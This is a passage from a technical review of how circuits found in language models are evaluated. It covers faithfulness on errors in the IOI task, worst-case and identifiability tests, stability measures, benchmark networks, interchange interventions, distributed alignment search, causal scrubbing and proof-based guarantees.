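Copy suppression also causes self-repair. When researchers ablate the name movers, the negative heads have less to suppress, so they stop lowering the logit difference. McDougall and colleagues attribute 39% of the self-repair in IOI to these two heads. A circuit that omits them therefore misrepresents both the model's confidence in its answer and what happens when the name movers are ablated.

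### Prompts the model gets wrong

Researchers usually test whether a circuit can do the task, but a circuit is supposed to explain the model, including its mistakes. In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang and colleagues measured how often circuits choose the same answer as the model, separately for prompts the model gets right and prompts it gets wrong. When the model is wrong, a circuit counts as agreeing only if it gives the same wrong answer.

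GPT-2 small chose the wrong name on 884 of 100,000 IOI prompts. A circuit that was always right would agree with the model on 99.1% of all prompts without reproducing a single error. These are the results for four circuits under mean ablation. The score is a normalised faithfulness score based on the logit difference:

| Circuit | Size | Score | Agreement when the model is right | Agreement when it is wrong |
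|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang's manual circuit | 26 heads | 0.956 | 99.5% | 15.2% |
| ACDC | 402 edges | 1.167 | 97.3% | 11.8% |
| EAP-IG | 6,498 edges | 0.987 | 99.1% | 41.7% |
| Edge Pruning (Bhaskar's learned masks) | about 260 edges | 1.486 | 98.3% | 11.4% |

With only two names to choose from, tossing a coin would reproduce 50% of the model's errors. All four circuits reproduce fewer because they usually give the right answer where the model doesn't. The three search methods selected circuits to match the model's full output, including its mistakes, so rewarding the right answer did not cause the gap.

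The gap depends on the ablation method. With resample ablation, the manual circuit reproduced 40.6% of the errors, but its agreement on correct answers fell to 91.2% and its score to 0.644. The EAP-IG circuit reproduced 51.4% of the errors and 97.8% of the correct answers.

When completing Python documentation, a task where the model is wrong on 35% of prompts, some of the gaps between circuits' agreement with the model on correct answers and on errors disappeared. EAP-IG's circuit agreed with the model on 65.6% of correct answers and 69.4% of errors under mean ablation, and on 66.3% of both under resample ablation. When Zhang and colleagues switched from mean to resample ablation, the manual circuit's gap shrank from 41.3 to 8.2 percentage points, mainly because its agreement on correct answers fell from 77.1% to 47.2%. A small gap is therefore a good sign only if the circuit's agreement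 is high on both correct answers and errors.

### Rare errors and close calls

A search might miss the causes of errors because so few of its prompts produce errors. Zhang and colleagues tested this by running ACDC on IOI again and giving errors half of the total weight. Agreement on errors rose from 9.3% to 37.0%, while agreement on correct answers fell from 98.7% to 91.0%. Searching on 500 errors and 500 correct answers gave 44.2% agreement on errors and 91.4% on correct answers. So the rarity of errors explains part of the gap. But on difficult science questions, the gap persisted even when the model answered 38.4% of the search prompts incorrectly. A circuit with 1% of the edges of a small Gemma model reproduced 80.3% of the correct answers and 54.4% of the wrong ones.

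Errors might also be hard to reproduce because the model only slightly prefers the wrong answer. If the margin is 0.1 logits, for example, almost any distortion can change the model's choice. To test this, Zhang and colleagues paired each error with a correct answer that the model preferred by nearly the same margin.

This made a large difference on some of the science questions. For a Llama circuit with 2% of the model's edges, agreement was 80.0% on all correct answers but 46.7% on the matched correct answers, below the 54.9% for errors. The circuit was unreliable on close calls, whether the model was right or wrong. For Gemma on an easier set of questions, gaps of 15 to 21 points between correct answers and errors remained at several circuit sizes.

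On IOI, matching hardly helped the manual circuit. Under mean ablation, it agreed with the model on 94.9% of the matched correct answers but only 14.8% of the model's errors. If the circuit's only problem were sensitivity to small distortions, it should have disagreed with the model about equally often in both groups. Something outside the circuit must be pushing the model towards the wrong name on the prompts it gets wrong.

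### Restoring the missing heads

Zhang and colleagues then searched for the missing parts by testing the effect of adding heads at particular token positions to the manual circuit. They rewarded additions that reproduced errors and penalised those that damaged correct answers. They selected 63 of 3,574 candidates.

On 26,000 new prompts with 225 errors, the original circuit reproduced 14.2% of the errors and the extended circuit reproduced 75.1%. Agreement on correct answers fell only from 99.3% to 98.9%. Random additions with the same structure reproduced a median of 29.3% of the errors and at most 41.3%, so including more of the model accounts for about a quarter of the improvement. Shifting the original circuit's logits towards the wrong name, without adding any heads, reproduced 20.4% of the errors with the same drop in agreement on correct answers. With resample ablation, the additions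 raised agreement on errors less, from 40.9% to 60.9%, but they also improved agreement on correct answers.

The extension reproduced 137 errors that the original circuit missed. One example of the task is "Then, Sara and Courtney went to the hospital. Courtney gave a bone to". The right answer is "Sara", but both the model and the extended circuit choose "Courtney". Some of the added heads carry information from the object, here "bone". When Zhang and colleagues replaced the object information from these heads with that of "snack", 107 of the 137 answers became correct.

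The information acts largely through heads already in the circuit. It alters the signal that the S-inhibition heads send to the name movers, so the name movers attend more to the wrong name. Inserting only the altered signal into the original circuit reproduced 120 of the 137 errors. When Zhang and colleagues changed the object but held the outputs of the S-inhibition heads fixed, 68 of the 107 corrections disappeared.

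In a second mechanism, five heads in the first layer change how the model represents the correct name, which makes the name movers less likely to retrieve it and the negative name movers more likely to suppress it. Inserting this change into the original circuit reproduced 35 of the errors.

Wang's account of how the model usually succeeds implies that the object should not matter, because the model only has to detect which name repeats. To explain most of the failures as well, the circuit has to grow from 26 head positions to 89, and the larger circuit still misses a quarter of the errors. Zhang and colleagues also warn that reproducing an error doesn't prove that a circuit reaches it the same way the model does.

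### Prompts where the circuit does worst

A circuit can also fail on prompts that the model handles well. uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, combined 1,000 prompts with 1,000 corrupted prompts for each of three published circuits and measured the KL divergence between circuit and model for all million pairs:

| Circuit | Average | 99th percentile | Worst pair |
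|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 5.15 | 9.25 | 14.64 |
| Python documentation | 3.91 | 8.03 | 12.07 |
| Year comparison | 2.09 | 4.23 | 5.31 |

The averages are high partly because the corrupted IOI prompts could have a different object and place as well as different names, so the ablation replaced more information than usual. The worst pairs are still useful because they can reveal something specific that the circuit lacks.

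For IOI, the worst pairs often involved a kiss or a necklace. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suggest that heads outside the circuit become active when the object is romantic. Zhang later found, on a different set of prompts, that information about the object changes the answer, which fits this idea.

For Python documentation, seven of the ten worst pairs used the same corrupted prompt, which had a parameter called "file". The circuit predicted "file" even though the original prompt did not contain it. The name came from the ablation, but it could only affect the answer because parts outside the circuit can influence which parameter name the model predicts.

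The year-comparison circuit's failures were less worrying. They occurred when the original prompt allowed very few answers, such as years after 94, and the corrupted prompt allowed almost any year. Even in the ten worst cases, the circuit and the model had the same top answer.

These are the worst cases in a random sample, so worse ones may exist. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso calculated how many samples are needed to bound a percentile. For example, the 99.5th percentile of 1,049 independent samples has a 95% chance of being at least as high as the true 99th percentile. Even then, the worst 1% of cases could be arbitrarily bad. The bound also applies only to the set of prompts that the researchers sampled from, and this IOI dataset had just eight possible objects.

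### Text unlike the discovery prompts

A description of a part can fit every prompt in a narrow dataset and be wrong elsewhere. McDougall and colleagues cite *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, a 2021 paper by Bolukbasi and colleagues, as a warning about explanations that don't generalise. Their own work shows that head 10.7, which fits the description "negative name mover" in IOI, suppresses copied words of many kinds on web text.

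The name "backup name mover" has a similar problem. Rushing and Nanda report that some of these heads also move names on ordinary text, even when nothing is ablated. When they gave the backup heads the residual stream that the name movers normally receive, the backup heads began moving names too. They may be ordinary name movers that do little in IOI because heads in earlier layers have already moved the name.

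Testing part of a network on random text can be inefficient, because most parts matter on only a few tokens. McDougall and colleagues instead looked at the 5% of word predictions that head 10.7 affected most, which accounted for half of its benefit to the model. In a sample of these predictions, 80% met their criteria for copy suppression. The other 20% are the natural place to look for anything else the head does.

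## Checking whether a different circuit would score as well

The tests so far examine one circuit at a time. Even if a circuit does well on all of them, another circuit in the same network might do equally well. Statisticians call a model identifiable if data can single out one set of values for its parameters. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) applied the term to interpretability, calling an explanation identifiable if no incompatible explanation meets the same criteria.

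### Counting the explanations of a tiny network

Méloux and colleagues trained a network with two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons and one output to compute XOR (exclusive or), which is 1 when exactly one input is 1. The network is small enough that they could test every circuit in it. They ran each circuit with all other neurons and connections removed, and found 85 that got every answer right.

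They then looked for logic gates that the neurons in each circuit could be computing. A neuron can fit more than one gate. Suppose a neuron's activation is 0 when both its inputs are 0, 1 when one of them is 1, and 2 when both are. The neuron is an OR gate if activations above 0.5 count as "on", and an AND gate if the threshold is 1.5. The possible interpretations multiply when a circuit contains several such neurons. The 85 circuits had 45,543 consistent interpretations in total, an average of about 536 each.

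Researchers can also start with an algorithm and look for places in the network where it could be running. Méloux and colleagues took two ways of building XOR from simpler gates and searched for neurons that could represent the intermediate gates. To test each match, they replaced the neurons' activations with ones from another input and checked whether the output changed as the algorithm predicted. Both algorithms had matches that passed perfectly, 159 in total.

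Some of these explanations may differ only slightly. For example, if a connection does nothing, the circuits with and without it both count towards the 85. Preferring smaller circuits would remove such duplicates, but Méloux and colleagues report that doing so still left more than one explanation. They also doubt that one extra node is a good reason to reject an entirely different explanation.

When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of algorithm placements rose from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation. Training a network to compute several gates at once reduced the counts. This is mildly encouraging for language models, which use the same parts for many tasks. But a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones still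 had 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

Researchers can search for alternative circuits, although they can't list every circuit in a language model. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (Sheng and Fu, 2026) cites work by Chen and colleagues, who penalised overlap between circuits during the search and found several structurally distinct circuits that were all faithful on the same task.

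### Whether there has to be one explanation

On a pragmatic view, several explanations are acceptable if each helps with prediction, control or decisions. Méloux and colleagues trace this view to the philosophers Bas van Fraassen and Peter Achinstein. Makelov and colleagues objected to a method for locating algorithms in networks because its interventions could activate dormant pathways and so misrepresent the mechanism. Wu and colleagues defended the method in 2024, partly on the pragmatic ground that its explanations still let people predict and manipulate the network.

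People who want to understand how the network works may not be satisfied with this. For them, Méloux and colleagues suggest stricter criteria from the theory of causal abstraction, developed by Beckers, Halpern, Geiger and others. These criteria would require an explanation to account for all the network's internal states and give a causal reason for leaving anything out. Vilas and colleagues instead propose validating each explanation with many different kinds of test.

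Méloux and colleagues don't choose between these positions, and they doubt that a unique explanation is always achievable. They compare the situation to classical mechanics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations assume different underlying entities but make the same predictions. The comparison fits some rival explanations better than others. If two circuits contain different neurons, ablating a neuron found in only one of them could provide evidence against one of the circuits. The OR and AND readings can also be tested against each other. If the neuron is an OR gate, activations of 1 and 2 mean the same thing, so swapping one for the other should not affect the output. Many rival explanations may therefore remain only because the tests were too weak, although the 159 placements had already passed a test of this kind.

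### Comparing a circuit with random ones

A simpler precaution is to check whether a circuit scores better than chance. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned this into a statistical test:

1. Measure how far the circuit's scores on the task are from the model's.
2. Build 100 random circuits of a chosen size by adding random paths from input to output.
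3. Take as the null hypothesis that the circuit is closer to the model than fewer than 90% of random circuits are.
4. Count how many of the 100 the circuit beats, and reject the null hypothesis if a count that high would have less than a 5% chance of occurring under it.

Beating 90 of the 100 is not enough, because this could easily happen by luck. The circuit has to beat at least 96.

The published circuits for IOI and year comparison beat random circuits even when the random circuits contained 90% of the model's edges. The circuits for Python documentation and for continuing repeated sequences (induction) beat random circuits with 30% of the edges. The 90% result is less impressive than it sounds, because even a random circuit that large can easily lack an edge the task needs. If a task needs 20 particular edges and a random circuit includes each with a probability of 90%, it includes all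 20 only 12% of the time. Beating random circuits shows that a circuit is not an arbitrary selection, but random sampling is a poor way to find a different circuit that scores as well.

Shi and colleagues also devised three stricter tests. For equivalence, the circuit and the model should be about equally likely to score higher on a random prompt. For independence, the model's scores after ablating the circuit should be statistically unrelated to the intact model's scores. For minimality, removing any edge in the circuit should matter more than removing an irrelevant one. To estimate the effect of irrelevant edges, they added a random path to the circuit, removed one of the newly added edges, and repeated this at least 1,000 times.

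| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two transformers compiled from known programs | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| IOI | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Year comparison | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Python documentation | Fail | Fail | Unclear |

The last entry is unclear because the paper lists the documentation circuit as minimal in its main results but reports in its appendix that fewer than half of the circuit's edges stood out from irrelevant ones. Shi and colleagues could remove about 20% of the edges from the IOI circuit and about 50% from the year comparison circuit with little effect on faithfulness. The IOI circuit outscored the model on 24% of prompts, and the other three circuits from trained models did so on 3% to 10%.

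The passes for equivalence and independence should be read with caution because both tests take as their null hypothesis that the circuit is good. A circuit passes unless the evidence against it is strong, so testing on fewer prompts makes passing easier. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure how often a bad circuit would pass. The induction circuit was the only one from a trained model to pass the independence test, and its dataset had only 40 sequences.

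Shi and colleagues also found that ablating each circuit always did more damage than ablating the same number of random edges outside it. But with corrupted prompts, ablating the IOI or year-comparison circuit did more damage than ablating the entire model. They concluded that damage alone is not enough to judge a circuit's quality.

### Changing the prompts and settings

If a search returns a different circuit each time the prompts change slightly, a single result is weak evidence for any particular set of edges. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) measured this variation for EAP and its variants on three language models and three tasks (IOI, subject-verb agreement and year comparison). They repeated the search on many versions of each dataset and calculated the Jaccard index of each pair of circuits, which is the number of edges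 the two circuits share divided by the number in at least one of them.

| Change to the dataset | Average Jaccard index | Prompts on which the circuit and model disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Resample the same prompts with replacement | 0.56 | 44% |
| Use new prompts for the same task | 0.79 | 30% |
| Paraphrase the prompts | 0.80 | 15% |

If two circuits have 100 edges each, an index of 0.56 means they share about 72 edges, and 0.80 means they share about 89.

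Resampling the same prompts changes the circuit more than replacing them. This may be because resampling with replacement repeats some prompts and typically leaves out over a third of the originals, so each search averages over fewer distinct prompts. The paraphrasing figures also exclude subject-verb agreement, so the rows are not strictly comparable.

The effect of an edge varies widely between prompts. For IOI in GPT-2 small, Méloux and colleagues computed the exact effect of every edge on every prompt and found that the standard deviation was often about half the mean. The standard deviation of EAP's estimates often exceeded their mean. A search that averages these estimates and keeps the top edges can therefore return a different circuit when the averages change slightly.

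Changing the settings had larger effects. On a year-comparison task in a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, EAP-IG found a circuit of 28 edges that disagreed with the model on 19% of prompts. Méloux and colleagues then took the median of the edge scores instead of the sum, and replaced activations with those from corrupted prompts instead of mean activations. The new circuit had 10 edges and disagreed with the model on 20% of prompts. The two circuits shared only three edges, for a Jaccard index of 0.086.

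This is good evidence that different circuits can score equally well. The lowest index, 0.071 on IOI, is much weaker evidence. All the IOI circuits in that comparison disagreed with the model on at least 69% of prompts, so the low index may show only that many different circuits match the model poorly.

Instability could mean that the network has several mechanisms, or that the search used too few prompts to identify the only one. More prompts would solve the second problem, but they would not help if several circuits were equally good. In GPT-2 small, the overlap indices for pairs of resampled circuits sometimes formed separate peaks, which Méloux and colleagues take as a sign that the search was alternating between distinct solutions. They also note that their measure counts all edges equally, so a circuit could have a stable core even if its other edges change between samples. They recommend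 resampling the prompts and reporting the average overlap along with the circuit.

### Choosing how to compare circuits

The amount of overlap also depends on what researchers compare. Sheng and Fu studied two networks trained to predict the next step of short logical proofs: an ordinary transformer and one with 75% of its weights fixed at zero. In each network, they ranked the attention heads by how many of the circuit's connections passed through them and compared the top ten.

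The Jaccard index was 0.666 on proofs that both networks got right, or about eight heads in common. But many heads had the same number of connections, and the program chose among tied heads in the order they were listed. When Sheng and Fu broke ties at random, the index fell to 0.028. The circuits and scores had not changed, so the apparent agreement came almost entirely from the order of the list.

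They also compared groups of connections, which gave an index of 0.163, while random selections weighted by score gave 0.155. Even a high index can be close to chance. Repeated extractions from the same network had indices of 0.78 to 0.80, but for the sparse network, random selections of the same size reached 0.75 to 0.77. Large selections from a small pool always overlap. For example, two random choices of 90 items out of 100 have an index of about 0.82.

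Two networks could carry out the same algorithm with differently numbered heads, so low overlap in head numbers doesn't show that either network contains several circuits for the task.

Other results were more robust. Sheng and Fu found parts of the sparse network that appeared in the circuits for compound proofs but not in the circuits for the simpler proofs that make them up. Ablating these parts lowered accuracy on compound proofs from at least 97.5% to between 29.5% and 94%, depending on the task, while accuracy on the simpler proofs stayed above 99%. Sheng and Fu ask researchers to report the random baseline and the rule for breaking ties, as well as which circuit they extracted and how.

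### Guaranteeing stability

Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, developed a way to guarantee that small changes to a dataset won't reverse the choice of parts. It works with any search method that does not depend on the order of the examples:

1. Make many copies of the dataset, deleting each example with probability p.
2. Run the search on every copy.
3. Include a part if it appears in more than a fraction τ of the resulting circuits, exclude it if it is missing from more than a fraction τ, and otherwise leave it undecided.
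4. Build the circuit from the included parts only.

Anani and colleagues typically used 1,000 copies, with p = 0.6 and τ = 0.95 for image models. Suppose 95% of the circuits include a neuron, and someone then replaces one example in the dataset. That example is deleted from 60% of the copies anyway, so replacing it can change the result in at most 40% of them, which leaves the neuron in at least 55% of the circuits.

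With r changes, there is a probability of pʳ that a copy contains none of the changed examples. The neuron's share can therefore fall by at most 1 − pʳ. Keeping it above one half gives the number of changes the guarantee covers:

$$r = \left\lfloor \frac{\log(1.5-\tau)}{\log p} \right\rfloor$$

The values above give r = 1. Deleting 99% of examples would raise r to 59 but leave each search with only about 1% of the data. The probabilities are estimated from a finite number of copies, so the guarantee holds with 99.9% confidence.

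Anani and colleagues say the circuit is guaranteed to stay the same, but the arithmetic supports a slightly weaker claim. The neuron keeps a majority, but its share could drop below 95%. Running the whole procedure on the new dataset would then leave the neuron undecided.

On IOI in GPT-2 small, the certified circuit reached 100% accuracy with 13% of the edges, while the ordinary EAP-IG circuit needed 30%. In the image classifier ResNet-101, certified circuits for individual classes reached 95% accuracy, compared with 83% for uncertified circuits and 78% for the full network. Outperforming the full network is a warning sign, as is a faithfulness score above 100%. Anani and colleagues also tested each circuit only on images of its own class, so a circuit that labeled every image "crocodile" would score 100% on crocodiles.

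The guarantee covers adding, removing or replacing a limited number of examples. It doesn't cover changes to the search method or ablation, and it doesn't show that the circuit is faithful, complete or unique. For example, a search that ignored the data and always returned the first ten heads on a list would produce a stable circuit. Anani and colleagues warn that people could mistake certified explanations for complete ones.

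### Networks whose mechanism is known

Researchers can check whether a search method recovers the right circuit only if they already know the network's mechanism. *Tracr* (2023) introduced a compiler that turns a readable program into the weights of a transformer. Conmy, Miller and Shi used these compiled transformers in their tests. Three search methods recovered the circuit of one of them perfectly once Miller and colleagues had matched the ablations.

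Compiled transformers are unusually easy cases because most of their weights and activations are zero and they have no superposition. A method could do well on them by ignoring everything that is zero, which would not work in a trained network.

In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) trained networks to follow a known circuit. They assigned each part of the circuit to particular attention heads or MLP blocks. During training, they replaced the network's activations for one part with those from another input, made the same replacement in the known circuit, and penalised any difference between the two outputs.

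An earlier version of this training left the unassigned heads and blocks unconstrained, so they could affect the answer even when the assigned ones behaved correctly. Gupta and colleagues also replaced activations in the unassigned heads and blocks, and penalised any resulting departure from the correct answer. They trained their networks until both checks succeeded on all the validation inputs. The collection contains 86 networks, 85 based on compiled programs and one on a simplified IOI circuit.

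On the 16 networks in the main evaluation, ACDC clearly outperformed subnetwork probing (p ≈ 0.0004), a method that learns which nodes to keep. Conmy and colleagues' earlier comparison, which relied partly on circuits found by hand, was much less clear. EAP-IG came close to ACDC, while EAP did poorly.

These networks resemble naturally trained ones more closely than compiled transformers do, both in the distribution of their weights and in how ablating the nodes that ACDC rejects affects their accuracy. But they are tiny and perform only one task each, so Gupta and colleagues say they have too few features to show superposition.

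The training also removes some of the main difficulties of naturally trained networks. It penalises any effect from unassigned heads, which leaves little room for backup heads or for computations spread thinly over many parts. The IOI network detects the repeated name, inhibits it and moves the other name, with a whole layer for each step. Wang's circuit in GPT-2 small also has heads that make the right answer less likely and heads that matter mainly when others fail. A method that fails on the simplified network is unlikely to do better on GPT-2 small, but one that succeeds has not been tested on either kind of head.

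## Testing the claimed algorithm as well as the list of parts

Researchers can find the right parts of a network and still describe them wrongly. For example, GPT-5's answer about the IOI circuit cites published head numbers but misdescribes how the S-inhibition heads work. Correcting the description would not change the circuit's faithfulness score, because the score depends only on which parts stay intact. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) notes that ablation in general can show whether a network uses a concept, but not how. To test a description, researchers have to derive falsifiable predictions from it.

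### Swapping activations between inputs

*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) presents the description as a causal model, a set of variables with a rule for computing each one from the others. Its example is a network that adds three numbers, x, y and z. The claimed algorithm computes S = x + y and then adds z. Researchers also have to specify the location, L, where the network stores S.

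They then make the same change in the algorithm and in the network:

1. Run the network on a base input, (1, 2, 3). The answer is 6.
2. Run it on a source input, (4, 5, 6), and save the activation at L.
3. Run the algorithm on the base input, but set S to its value for the source input, 4 + 5 = 9. The algorithm now gives 9 + 3 = 12.
4. Run the network on the base input again with the saved activation at L, and check whether it also gives 12.

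Geiger and colleagues call this an interchange intervention. It is the same operation as activation patching, but the algorithm predicts the exact output, so an output that changes to the wrong number is evidence against the algorithm.

One swap is rarely enough. Each number in (4, 5, 6) is 3 higher than its counterpart in (1, 2, 3), so the network would also give 12 if L held x + z or y + z. Another source input, (2, 4, 7), separates all the possibilities:

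| What the network uses from L | Output with source (4, 5, 6) | Output with source (2, 4, 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 6 | 6 |
| x | 9 | 7 |
| y | 9 | 8 |
| z | 9 | 10 |
| x + y | 12 | 9 |
| x + z | 12 | 11 |
| y + z | 12 | 12 |
| x + y + z | 15 | 13 |

If the network and the algorithm agree for every pair of inputs and every variable, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network. Trained networks rarely match an algorithm perfectly, so researchers report interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps on which the two agree.

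Swaps also test whether later layers use the information in an activation, which probes can't test. A probe is a separate model that researchers train to read information from activations. If the activation at L is correlated with z, for instance, a probe would find this even if the network never uses that information.

Geiger and colleagues used the method on two models that classify how the meanings of two sentences are related. A tree-shaped logical algorithm generated the dataset's labels. A model based on BERT, an early transformer, scored 88% on the task, and swaps showed that it partly followed this algorithm. An older kind of network scored 46% and showed no sign of following it.

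### Learning where a variable is stored

A network may spread S over many neurons that also do other things, so swapping whole neurons would change too much. Distributed alignment search (DAS) looks for directions instead. It learns a matrix R whose k columns are perpendicular directions of length 1, and swaps only the part of the activation that lies along them:

$$h_{\text{new}} = h_{\text{base}} + R R^{\top}\,(h_{\text{source}} - h_{\text{base}})$$

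Training adjusts R until the network's output after a swap matches the algorithm's prediction as often as possible. The network's own weights stay fixed.

Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, trained GPT-2 small to add three numbers, x, y and z, each from 1 to 10. At each layer, they used DAS to look for each number, each sum of two numbers, and the full sum. Up to layer 4, they could find x, y and z separately. At layer 11, they could find only the full sum. Between these layers, no sum of two numbers fitted perfectly, but x + y fitted better than the other two, probably because GPT-2 processes text from left to right and can combine x and y before it reaches z. The network seems to move gradually from one stage to the next, and to be at different stages for different inputs.

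The full-sum hypothesis had perfect accuracy at every layer, even where the network had not yet added anything. It claims only that some part of the activation determines the answer. Swapping enough of the activation makes the network give the source input's answer, as predicted. Pîslar and colleagues call it the trivial model because its perfect score does not show how the network adds.

An imperfect score is also hard to interpret. Pîslar and colleagues ask whether 70% accuracy means that an algorithm is mostly right or completely misleading. It could be completely misleading if, on a yes-or-no task, the algorithm predicts that 70% of swaps will leave the answer unchanged. Swapping an activation that the network ignores never changes the answer, so these swaps would score 70%. Researchers should therefore report accuracy separately for the swaps that the algorithm predicts will change the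 answer.

Pîslar and colleagues' solution is to assign different inputs to different algorithms and leave the inputs that fit none of them to the trivial model. They measure the strength of the combined explanation by the share of inputs that a non-trivial algorithm covers. On a task with 64 logical expressions, one combination covered 75% of the inputs with perfect accuracy, while each algorithm alone covered 50% or less. When they lowered the required accuracy to 80%, both single algorithms and combinations covered every input.

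However, their procedure groups the inputs by which swaps succeeded, so the combined explanation partly records where each algorithm happens to work. It would be more convincing if a simple rule assigned inputs to groups and the rule held for new inputs.

### When a swap activates a dormant pathway

DAS can also find a direction that changes the answer as predicted even though the intact network never uses that direction. Makelov and colleagues described this subspace illusion in 2023.

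The equation for DAS shows how it can happen. Take an activation with two entries, d and q. The value of d is −1 for the base input and +1 for the source, but later layers ignore it. Later layers do respond to q, and would change their answer if it rose to 1, but q is 0 on every input. These are the results of four swaps:

| What researchers swap | New value of (d, q) | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| d | (1, 0) | Unchanged |
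| q | (−1, 0) | Unchanged |
| The whole activation | (1, 0) | Unchanged |
| The diagonal direction between d and q | (0, 1) | Changed |

The difference between the two activations is (2, 0), and its component along the diagonal is (1, 1). Adding this to the base activation, (−1, 0), gives (0, 1). The swap has used the information in d to set q to a value it never takes in an ordinary run. DAS is prone to finding such directions because its training rewards any direction that produces the predicted answer.

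Wu and colleagues' pragmatic defence of the method holds if the goal is to control the network, but it doesn't settle how the intact network works. Geiger and colleagues themselves make this distinction when they discuss steering, or changing a model's behaviour by editing its activations. They point out that someone can know how to control a network's reasoning without knowing how it reasons, and that an edit can push activations to values that no input produces.

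A useful check is to compare the effect of swapping one direction with that of swapping the whole activation. In the example, swapping the direction changes the answer but swapping the whole activation does not. This is a warning sign of an illusion but not proof, because another part of the activation can cancel the effect of a real mechanism.

### A flexible map can fit any algorithm

DAS allows only linear maps between activations and variables, though networks might store some variables in more complicated ways. More flexible maps could capture those variables, but *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) proves that with no limit on the map, any network perfectly matches any algorithm under fairly weak assumptions, including that different inputs produce different activations.

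An unrestricted map can work like a lookup table. It can recognise the input from the activation, compute whatever variable the algorithm requires, and write back an activation that makes the network give the predicted answer. In that case, the map performs the computation that researchers attribute to the network.

This also happens in practice. With nonlinear maps, interchange intervention accuracy exceeded 80% in networks with random weights, which had not learned any algorithm. A score of 85% for a trained network would therefore be weak evidence that it uses the claimed algorithm if researchers had used equally flexible maps. They can check for this problem by fitting the same kind of map to an untrained copy of the network.

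The proof doesn't apply if the maps are restricted to linear ones, but linear maps may miss real variables, such as the nonlinear features found in small recurrent networks. A high score can't justify the kind of map researchers choose, so they need independent reasons for it.

### Causal scrubbing

Chan and colleagues at Redwood Research proposed causal scrubbing in 2022. Researchers using it change everything that should be irrelevant under the hypothesis and check whether the answer stays the same, whereas in an interchange intervention they change a variable and check whether the answer changes as predicted.

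Geiger and colleagues set out the procedure as an algorithm that works backwards from the output. For the three-number addition, with the base input (1, 2, 3), it could go like this:

1. Pick an input that has the same answer according to the hypothesis, such as (2, 0, 4).
2. For the location that supposedly holds x + y, pick an input with the same x + y as (2, 0, 4), such as (1, 1, 9).
3. For the location that supposedly holds z, pick an input with the same z as (2, 0, 4), such as (7, 5, 4).
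4. Take the activations for all connections that the hypothesis leaves out from random inputs.
5. Run the rest of the network on this mixture and compare its answer with the original answer, 6.

The two locations should now supply 2 and 4, so the answer should still be 6 even though no activation comes from the base input. If the location for x + y also depends on something else that affects the answer, such as the order of x and y, the answer may change. In a deeper network, researchers repeat the choice at every layer back to the input. They average over many runs and report how much of the network's performance remains, for example as loss recovered.

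Causal scrubbing is stricter than a faithfulness score. When researchers ablate everything outside a circuit, the parts inside still receive the actual input. Causal scrubbing also replaces the activations of those parts with ones that should be equivalent if the description is right. For instance, suppose the hypothesis is that an induction head finds "Sally" only because "Aunt" comes before it. Researchers could replace the information about the previous word with the same information from another text in which a name follows "Aunt". If the head's predictions get worse, it must also have been using something else, perhaps a longer phrase.

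But causal scrubbing doesn't detect some wrong descriptions. Geiger and colleagues point out that it uses the algorithm only to choose equivalent inputs and never changes a variable in the algorithm itself, so it doesn't penalise hypotheses that include too much detail. Suppose L holds only x + y, but the hypothesis is that L stores x and y separately. The replacement inputs will then have the same x and the same y, and therefore the same sum, so the answer won't change. The hypothesis gets a perfect score even though L doesn't store x and y separately.

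An interchange intervention could expose this error. With the base input (1, 2, 3) and the source input (4, 5, 6), replacing only x with its source value should give 4 + 2 + 3 = 9. If L holds only the sum, swapping it gives 12, and there is no part of it we could swap to get 9.

In the extreme case, the hypothesis is that every part of the network matters and distinguishes every input from every other. Each input is then equivalent only to itself, so causal scrubbing changes nothing and the score is perfect. Like the trivial model in Pîslar's experiment, this hypothesis can't fail because it rules nothing out.

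Both methods also depend on the dataset. If every question in it is in French and every statement is in English, "this head detects questions" and "this head detects French" lead to the same swaps and predictions. Researchers need English questions or French statements to tell which description is right.

### Turning an explanation into a proof

Swaps and scrubbing usually test only a sample of inputs. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross and colleagues proved accuracy guarantees that cover all inputs for small attention-only transformers that find the largest number in a list.

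Researchers can always prove how accurate a model is without understanding it, by running it on every input and counting the right answers. The explanation has to make the proof shorter. Suppose a model receives lists of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. There are about 16.8 million such lists. If the explanation is that an attention head always gives the most weight to the largest number, part of the proof might need to compare only the 4,096 possible pairs of numbers.

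The shorter proof gives a looser bound on the model's accuracy. Because it doesn't check each list, it has to combine the worst case for each pair, even if those worst cases never occur together in a real list. Proof length and the tightness of the bound therefore have to be judged together. Running every input gives the exact accuracy but is the longest proof, while a very short proof may guarantee almost nothing.

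Unexplained details make the bounds much looser. Suppose the explained part of a model gives the right answer a lead of 4 logits, and each of 100 unexplained terms can change this lead by up to 0.1. If the terms vary independently, they mostly cancel out and typically change the lead by about 1 or less, so the right answer would almost always stay ahead. But a proof can't rely on this cancellation unless the explanation accounts for it. Otherwise, the proof has to allow for a total change of 10 logits, which is enough to reverse the answer. In a model with several layers, the proof also has to carry the worst case from one layer into the next.

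The modular addition MLP shows the same problem in a trained network. Yip and colleagues compared two ways of checking what the MLP does. Running it on all inputs takes a number of operations proportional to

$$n \times d_{\text{mlp}} \times d_{\text{model}}$$

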